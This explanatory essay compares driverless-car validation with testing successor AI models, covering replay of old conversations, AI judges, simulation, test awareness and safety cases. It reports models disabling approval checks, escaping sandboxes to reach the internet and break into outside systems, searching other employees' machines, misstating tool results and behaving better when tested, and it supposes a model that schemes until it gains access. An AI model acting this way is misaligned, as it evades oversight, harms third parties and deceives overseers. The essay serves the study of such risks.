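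In 41 tests with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the worst was about eight times too low. Importance sampling on the same runs did much worse in some cases. One of its estimates was 77 times too low because none of the programs that accounted for the real failures appeared among the amplified ones. The motorcyclist failure in simulated traffic goes uncounted for the same reason.

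ALE requires that both models divide text into the same units and that the change between them raise or lower the failure rate. These conditions suit an update to an existing model better than a successor trained from scratch. The tests used fixed prompts and short pieces of code, so the estimates do not show how often real users would encounter the failures.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer with many users can test a new model on their real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of conversations with the old model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. AI judges count instances of 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release,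 the researchers repeat the measurements on real traffic to check the forecast rates.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models. When the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in 7.

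It was less good at predicting the rates themselves. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very accurate and others were badly wrong:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Stating as fact something its reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
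| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which a developer most needs to know about. The test was less strict than a forecast made before release, because the researchers revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before they looked at the results.

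The browser forecast was 21 times too low. To separate the causes of error, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model was the same, any difference from real use had to come mainly from the replay system. They concluded that the replay system caused most of the largest errors, and that with a perfect one the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. An inaccurate driving simulator causes the same problem, but an AI developer has far more data to check for it.

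Replay at this scale can't rule out very rare behaviours. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers set a threshold of one in 35,000 for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour. This threshold is higher than the rule of three would give because they assumed the audit would notice a new kind only after ten cases and allowed for up to ten new kinds. In a service with a billion conversations a week, a behaviour just below the threshold could occur more than 28,000 times a week. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only a 7% chance of appearing in the sample.

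Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. A developer can't run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it damages them. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had no extra information, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real thing 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model could use the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler method, which tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations and replaces any tool that would change something with an imitation. These tests can detect that an agent called the wrong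 tool, but not how the call would affect the real system.

### When the traffic changes

A low failure rate on old conversations is good evidence about the new model only if people use it as they used the old one. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 attempts at a task that makes up one in 10,000 conversations. Its overall failure rate is one in ten million. If the successor is much better at that task and the task's share of conversations rises to 1%, the overall rate becomes one in 100,000, even if the successor is no more likely to fail at it.

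User traffic also changes while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. A developer who compares last month's rate with this month's may therefore be measuring a change in the users. The developer can avoid this by giving both models the same conversations, whereas two versions of a car cannot be tested in identical conditions on a public road.

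In the same study, replaying WildChat conversations that were two or three years old instead of recent ones raised the average forecast error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That loss of accuracy is fairly small, so outsiders without access to private data can make rough forecasts. But WildChat consists of ordinary chats, so the result is only weak evidence about agents, whose uses are changing faster.

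A replay of past conversations cannot include those that people will have only once the new model exists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that records of past work omit tasks rejected before they reached the model, and that a new model can change which tasks people submit and how carefully they review the results. It recommends running the new model alongside the old one without using the new model's output, then giving the new model a small share of the real work. Some users will still be the first to encounter unknown failures, as in the staged release of driverless cars.

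### Errors made by the judge

Researchers have to define failure before an AI judge can count failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each of several models. Gemma failed to refuse in 14% of its answers but produced almost no gibberish, while 6% of GPT-OSS's answers were gibberish. How the two models compare depends on whether a failure means a harmful answer, any failure to refuse, or any unusable answer.

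Even with a clear definition, the judge will make mistakes. If p is the true rate of the behaviour, s is the share of real cases that the judge flags and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake, then

flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge catches every real case and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 10,000. If the behaviour occurs once per million conversations, the judge will flag about 101 per million, and 100 of those will be mistakes. If the successor doubles the true rate, the flagged rate rises only to 102 per million. Detecting that increase would take about 1.3 billion conversations from each model, instead of the 19 million needed with a judge that makes no mistakes.

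Sampling more conversations doesn't help if the judge treats the two models differently. A successor with a slightly different writing style might raise the rate of false alarms from 100 to 101 per million, which would look the same as the behaviour doubling from one to two per million. The judge's false-alarm rate therefore limits how rare a behaviour it can measure on its own, and for some judges that rate is high. Williams and colleagues asked an AI model to tell real conversations from tests, and it classified 5.38% of the real ones as tests. Many of these came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

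People can lower the floor by rereading the conversations the judge flags. In the comparison with 19 million conversations from each model, they would have about 1,900 to read for the old model and slightly more for the new one, which would take a few days. Rereading removes most of the false alarms but doesn't find the cases the judge misses. If the judge misses half of them, the test for a rate of one in ten million needs 60 million conversations without a flag instead of 30 million.

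Measuring how many cases the judge misses is much harder. If it misses one case per million conversations, people would have to read about 3 million unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding a missed case. They can test the judge on invented or previously known cases instead, but real cases may look different. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable model could misbehave in ways that its judge doesn't detect, and the missed cases would then include some of the most serious.

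## Which conditions of driving validation hold for general-purpose AI successors

Engineers who validate cars seldom have to deal with an AI judge that misses the most serious failures, and driving is easier to validate in other ways too. Cars work in a limited domain, engineers share a language for describing what happens there, and simulators can use known physics. Crashes are easy to recognise, and human drivers provide a benchmark. Traffic stays much the same when a car gets better software, cars don't recognise tests and drive more carefully during them, and a crash usually hurts only people nearby.

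To see how many of these conditions hold for an AI model, suppose a company uses an agent to manage its 2,000 computers. The agent installs updates, opens and closes staff accounts and restores lost files. It has done 100,000 jobs without causing serious damage, and the company is about to replace the model inside it with a successor.

The automation researcher Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, expects the lessons of driverless cars to apply fairly directly. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings argues that driving software and language models both make statistical guesses from their training data, so both fail in ways that are hard to predict, perform badly when the world differs from the data, and need constant maintenance. Koopman and Widen suggest more cautiously that their definitions of safety for driverless cars might help with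 other autonomous systems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more sceptical, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control.

### Limits on where the agent may work

The agent's operational design domain (ODD) would list the machines it may change, the commands it may run, the hours it may work and the people whose requests it may accept. For example, the agent might be allowed to update staff laptops only at night, at most 50 an hour, and never to touch the payroll server. A general-purpose model has no such limits, but a company can set them for a particular deployment. Cummings wants regulators to do something similar by defining operating boundaries for systems that use AI and issuing permits based on those boundaries.

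In one respect the agent's limits are easier to enforce than a car's. A driverless car has to detect for itself that fog has put it outside its ODD. If the payroll server rejects the agent's password, the agent can't log in with it, whatever the model outputs. The company can also keep the same permissions when it changes the model. This is the best argument that narrow deployments restore some of the structure that driving has.

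But permissions control what the agent can reach, and much of the danger comes from what it does there. The agent needs administrator rights on every laptop to install updates, and those rights also let it delete everything on the laptops. A routine password reset becomes dangerous if the person asking is an impostor. The company can require a human to approve the riskiest commands, but an employee who sees hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

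Models also sometimes remove limits themselves. OpenAI describes a model that needed a work-tracking tool. To reach it, the model started a second coding session with approval checks and isolation turned off, although it could have used the tool with both on. OpenAI judged the incident low severity, but an agent that did this on 2,000 computers would be operating outside the conditions in which the company tested it.

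Evidence from a narrow deployment applies mainly to deployments like it. The 100,000 jobs came from one company's computers, and a hospital with different software and permissions could learn little from them. A developer that sells the successor to 10,000 companies needs a separate argument for each kind of deployment, or a general argument that doesn't rely on the deployments being limited.

### Scenarios made of words

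Engineers could describe some of the agent's tasks much as they describe a cut-in. The table gives a possible logical scenario for one such task, closing a departing employee's account.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the employee's last day | 0 to 90 days | 3 days |
| Computers the account can log in to | 1 to 40 | 6 |
| Shared folders that only this account controls | 0 to 500 | 12 |
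| Automatic tasks that run under the account | 0 to 20 | 1 |
| Sender of the request | Manager, personnel office, the employee, a stranger | Manager |

If the one automatic task pays the company's suppliers, closing the account stops the payments, so the task is a triggering condition. The agent has a performance insufficiency if it looks for such tasks and misses them, and a specification insufficiency if nobody told it to look for them.

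Engineers can write this table because computers keep lists of accounts, folders and tasks, but engineers have no comparable parameter for the wording of the request. A manager who writes "lock her out today" might mean one computer, every computer or the building. Small changes of wording can matter a great deal, as Angell and colleagues' estimates for harmful requests showed. Cars have a milder version of this problem. Cummings notes that a car can behave very differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the sun's angle. But engineers can measure that angle and test at regular intervals. They have no similar scale for wording, so they can't tell which requests lie between two they have tested.

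Some triggering conditions are hard to think of because they involve something missing. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model found that a computing resource it expected had disappeared. It then logged in to other machines belonging to the employee it worked for, and tried but failed to get into some belonging to other employees. A switched-off laptop might be enough to trigger the same behaviour in the company's agent.

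A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain circumstances. It lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. These forms would be the AI counterpart of ISO 21448's unknown unsafe scenarios.

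Automated auditing is the nearest substitute for a complete catalogue of scenarios. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, for instance to test what the agent does when the server it has to update no longer exists. One AI model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the responses of the computers the agent works with. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. Another model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. In a first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions.

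Like adaptive stress testing for cars, Petri can find failures but doesn't provide a failure rate. The failures it can find also depend on the instructions people write. In its first trial, some models tried to report their employer for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea. They may have been following a familiar kind of story. If so, the audit is a poor guide to how they would behave in a real workplace.

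### Simulating a company

A traffic simulator can be realistic partly because vehicles and light obey known laws. The agent's surroundings are mostly software, which engineers can copy exactly, whereas no driving simulator reproduces a road that precisely. The company could build a replica of 50 of its computers, have the successor repeat old jobs on them, and compare every changed file with the old agent's results. OpenAI uses past work in a similar way, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It replays records from its coding tool, Codex, to measure how a new model tends to behave before staff can use it for real work.

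The replica leaves out the employees who answer the agent's questions, the suppliers who change their websites and the attackers who send false requests. An AI model can simulate them, and Williams and colleagues made its imitations very hard to tell from real sessions by giving it the original session to work from. But if the successor asks an employee something the old agent never asked, the record contains no answer. The simulation is therefore least reliable where the successor differs most from the old agent, and those differences are what the company wants to know about.

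A simulated car can't affect real traffic, but an AI agent may be able to act outside its test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the evaluation partner's setup had connected them to the internet.

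On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a search exercise found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It did this through a badly configured service for looking up network addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. A company that tests its agent on a replica therefore has to check that the replica is isolated as well as realistic.

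### Noticing a failure and comparing it with a person's

People usually notice a crash at once, but months may pass before anyone finds out that an AI agent has given one employee access to another's files. Anthropic, for example, did not find one January incident until August. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like its first three, using an AI agent to decide where to look, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that included this fourth incident. Anthropic found it while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator.

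Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the earlier search, though it still depends on the initial scan flagging the right transcripts and on Claude recognising what happened in them. Protective software can also fail unnoticed. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points to an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological misuse, which the company did not notice at the time.

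The company in the example can define some failures precisely enough for a simple program to detect. For example, every login by the agent should match an open request, and every deleted file should have a backup. A login without a request would serve as a safety performance indicator. The company would have to keep the log on a machine the agent can't change. Mistakes of judgement are harder to define. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, its login would still pass the check, because the impostor's request counts as a request.

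Human drivers' crash rates come from trillions of miles of driving, but there is no comparable national record of how often system administrators delete the wrong files. The company could count the mistakes in its own past jobs, if staff reported them. It would still have to choose whether to compare mistakes per job or total mistakes over a period. Suppose people make one serious mistake per 1,000 jobs and the successor makes one per 10,000. If the company does 50 times as many jobs because the successor is faster, it will have five times as many serious mistakes.

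The old agent is a more practical benchmark. The company can give the old agent and its successor the same 5,000 jobs on identical replicas, but the comparison can only show whether the successor is better or worse at those jobs. If both would obey the same impostor, the company would not learn this from the difference in their scores or from the old agent's clean record.

### What a more capable successor can reach

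New driving software changes what a car encounters on the road only a little. Pedestrians may become bolder around cautious cars, and the company may deploy a better car on harder streets, but those streets already existed. The hazards around a general-purpose AI agent depend much more on its abilities. A badly configured server is harmless if the agent can't exploit it, but becomes a hazard when a more capable successor can.

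An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how this happens. During a cybersecurity evaluation, models running as separate agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. They exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for distributing software packages, and they used the same service to get around the controls on internet access. They also broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the AI company Hugging Face. A less capable model could have run in that environment for years without finding this route to the internet, and its record would have been no evidence that the environment could contain its successor.

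People also change the conditions the successor works in. If it does its first jobs well, the company may let it manage the payroll server and check its work less often. Cummings makes a related point that when cars move to a city with different buses, the fleet's model of a bus may no longer be accurate. The remedy there is new data and maintenance. The company can treat each extra permission it gives the successor as a new deployment that needs its own evidence, just as a robotaxi company should before it enters a snowy city.

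To rely on old limits, the company also needs to know what the successor can do, and this is becoming harder to measure. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Most autonomy tests had become too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities, so the finding about capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

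OpenAI continually tests the boundary around its models instead of relying on a fixed one. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out of their isolation. This test is sensible because the attackers improve along with the models that must be contained. It is weakest just after training produces a successor more capable than any of the attackers.

### A model that can recognise a test

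When a car passes 1,000 simulated cut-ins, engineers may question whether the simulation is accurate, but they don't have to ask whether the car drove well because it recognized the simulation. Some AI models, however, can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both people and models did better with transcripts of agents than with chats.

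The ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they are aware of being tested for alignment than when they are not. After the researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid such actions, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. Test awareness may explain part of that fall, so it is uncertain how much would carry over to real use.

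A simple calculation shows the size of the possible error. Suppose the successor fails at some rate when it takes a job to be real, and never fails when it takes a job to be a test. Let r be the share of tests it recognises and f the share of real jobs it mistakes for tests. Then

failure rate in real use / failure rate in tests = (1 − f) / (1 − r)

In Williams and colleagues' study, a model mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. If a successor makes this mistake equally often, recognises 90% of tests, and fails at a constant rate only when it believes it is in real use, its true failure rate is 9.5 times the measured one. If it recognises 99.9% of tests, the true rate is 950 times the measured one. More tests would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate, as happens when importance sampling misses a kind of failure. If the successor recognises every test, the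 tests provide no information about its failure rate in real use.

One remedy is to make tests indistinguishable from real jobs. In the formula, r then equals f, and the measured rate is correct however readily the successor treats a job as a test. So replaying real work is much better than inventing puzzles. But the most dangerous situations are the hardest to disguise. A developer won't give an untested model a password to the real payroll system, and a fake password to a fake system may reveal the test.

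Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is in an exercise may attack a server that it would leave alone in real work, so the failure rate in security tests can't be used directly as the failure rate for the company's agent.

METR (2026) raised the problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the report mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed. Cotra adds that companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

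The statistics would be even less reliable for a model with aims of its own. The rule of three assumes that every job has the same, independent chance of failure. But a model that wanted to copy the company's data might do 100,000 jobs perfectly and start copying only when it got access to the payroll server. Those 100,000 jobs would provide almost no evidence about what the model would do with that access, even if they were all real jobs.

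Cummings and Koopman could fairly reply that many of the failures seen so far look more ordinary than scheming. The model that searched other machines for a missing resource was caught, and a patient schemer would presumably have been more careful. Methods borrowed from autonomous-vehicle validation should work well against ordinary failures, but they provide weaker evidence about scheming, because a model that successfully hid its aims would leave no incident to examine.

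For the second possibility, security engineering offers a better approach than using reliability statistics to estimate how often the successor will misbehave. The company can assume that it will try to, and test whether it could succeed. Engineers can give another model the successor's permissions, have it try to steal the payroll data, and count how often the monitoring stops it. This test doesn't depend on the successor behaving naturally, but the attacking model still has to be about as capable as the successor.

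### Failures that spread

Most car crashes involve a few people in one place. Driverless cars already fit this condition less well because they share software and networks. Cummings describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their remote operators. Still, those cars blocked one area and could not disable cars made by another company.

An agent can harm people outside the company that uses it. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its usual practice at the time, and the anti-hacking safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected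 real people and organisations. These conditions were much more permissive than an office's should be, so the 21% is not an estimate of how often the company's agent would do this. But even one such run can harm people who never agreed to use the model.

If the successor updates all 2,000 laptops at once, a bad update could stop the whole office. The company's limit of 50 an hour slows the spread and gives staff time to react. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system detected the agent within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the work stopped 2.5 hours after that. At the limited rate, the successor would change 125 laptops in those 2.5 hours. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or system still has to decide to give the order.

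Limits at one company don't address failures that many companies share. If 10,000 companies use the same successor, a single misleading web page could cause the same mistake in all of them on the same day, even if the average number of incidents per job is low. Insurers and regulators would therefore need to consider how many failures could plausibly happen at once, as well as the average. A developer could reduce the number of simultaneous failures by releasing the successor to a few companies at a time.

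### Building the argument for a successor

No single test can settle whether a successor is safe, so AI developers have begun to adopt the safety case. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

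OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, applies this approach to a model's whole development. It divides development into three stages and requires a review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff begin using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so the company relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring. For public release, which brings many more users and tasks, OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models and reviews the alerts from internal use.

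This sequence resembles the staged release of driverless cars, except that each stage also changes what the model can reach. A robotaxi fleet that grows from 100 cars to 1,000 in one city mostly does more of the same driving, but a model that leaves isolation enters a different domain. Hours without incident in the first stage are therefore weaker evidence about the second than they would be for robotaxis.

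Anthropic's August report argues in more detail that the company's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment should cause little harm, and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It supports the last claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the company trained its current models, and alignment tests. It also argues that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from the remaining misalignment. Several of these arguments support one another only if they don't share a weakness. Evaluation awareness, for example, could make both the earlier and current models look better than they are.

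Evidence about earlier models may not carry over to a successor. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk from the company's deployed models to be very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied this assessment to future models within a stated scope. This reasoning is sound if the scope excludes models with important new abilities. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

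Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

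METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. The company's position and METR's are compatible. A shuttle bus that can't exceed 10 mph may be very unlikely to kill anyone, even if nobody has properly tested its software. The speed limit is a good reason to let the bus carry passengers, but it is not evidence about whether the same software would be safe at 60 mph.

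An argument that a system is safe because it lacks some capability is therefore the least likely to hold for a successor, which developers usually build to be more capable. The company in the example can no longer assume that the agent is unable to get around its permissions, logs and staged updates, though it can keep these measures and check that each still works against the new model.

Public use provides evidence that is missing before release. In its March 2026 review of Opus 4.6 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*), METR said it would have been less confident in Anthropic's conclusion if the model had not already been in public use. Relying on this evidence is reasonable, but it raises the same circular problem as with driverless cars, because some of the evidence needed to justify release is available only after release. Cotra argues that companies should publish more of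 their evidence about risk, because outsiders can't audit a safety case properly until the field has agreed on what counts as good evidence.
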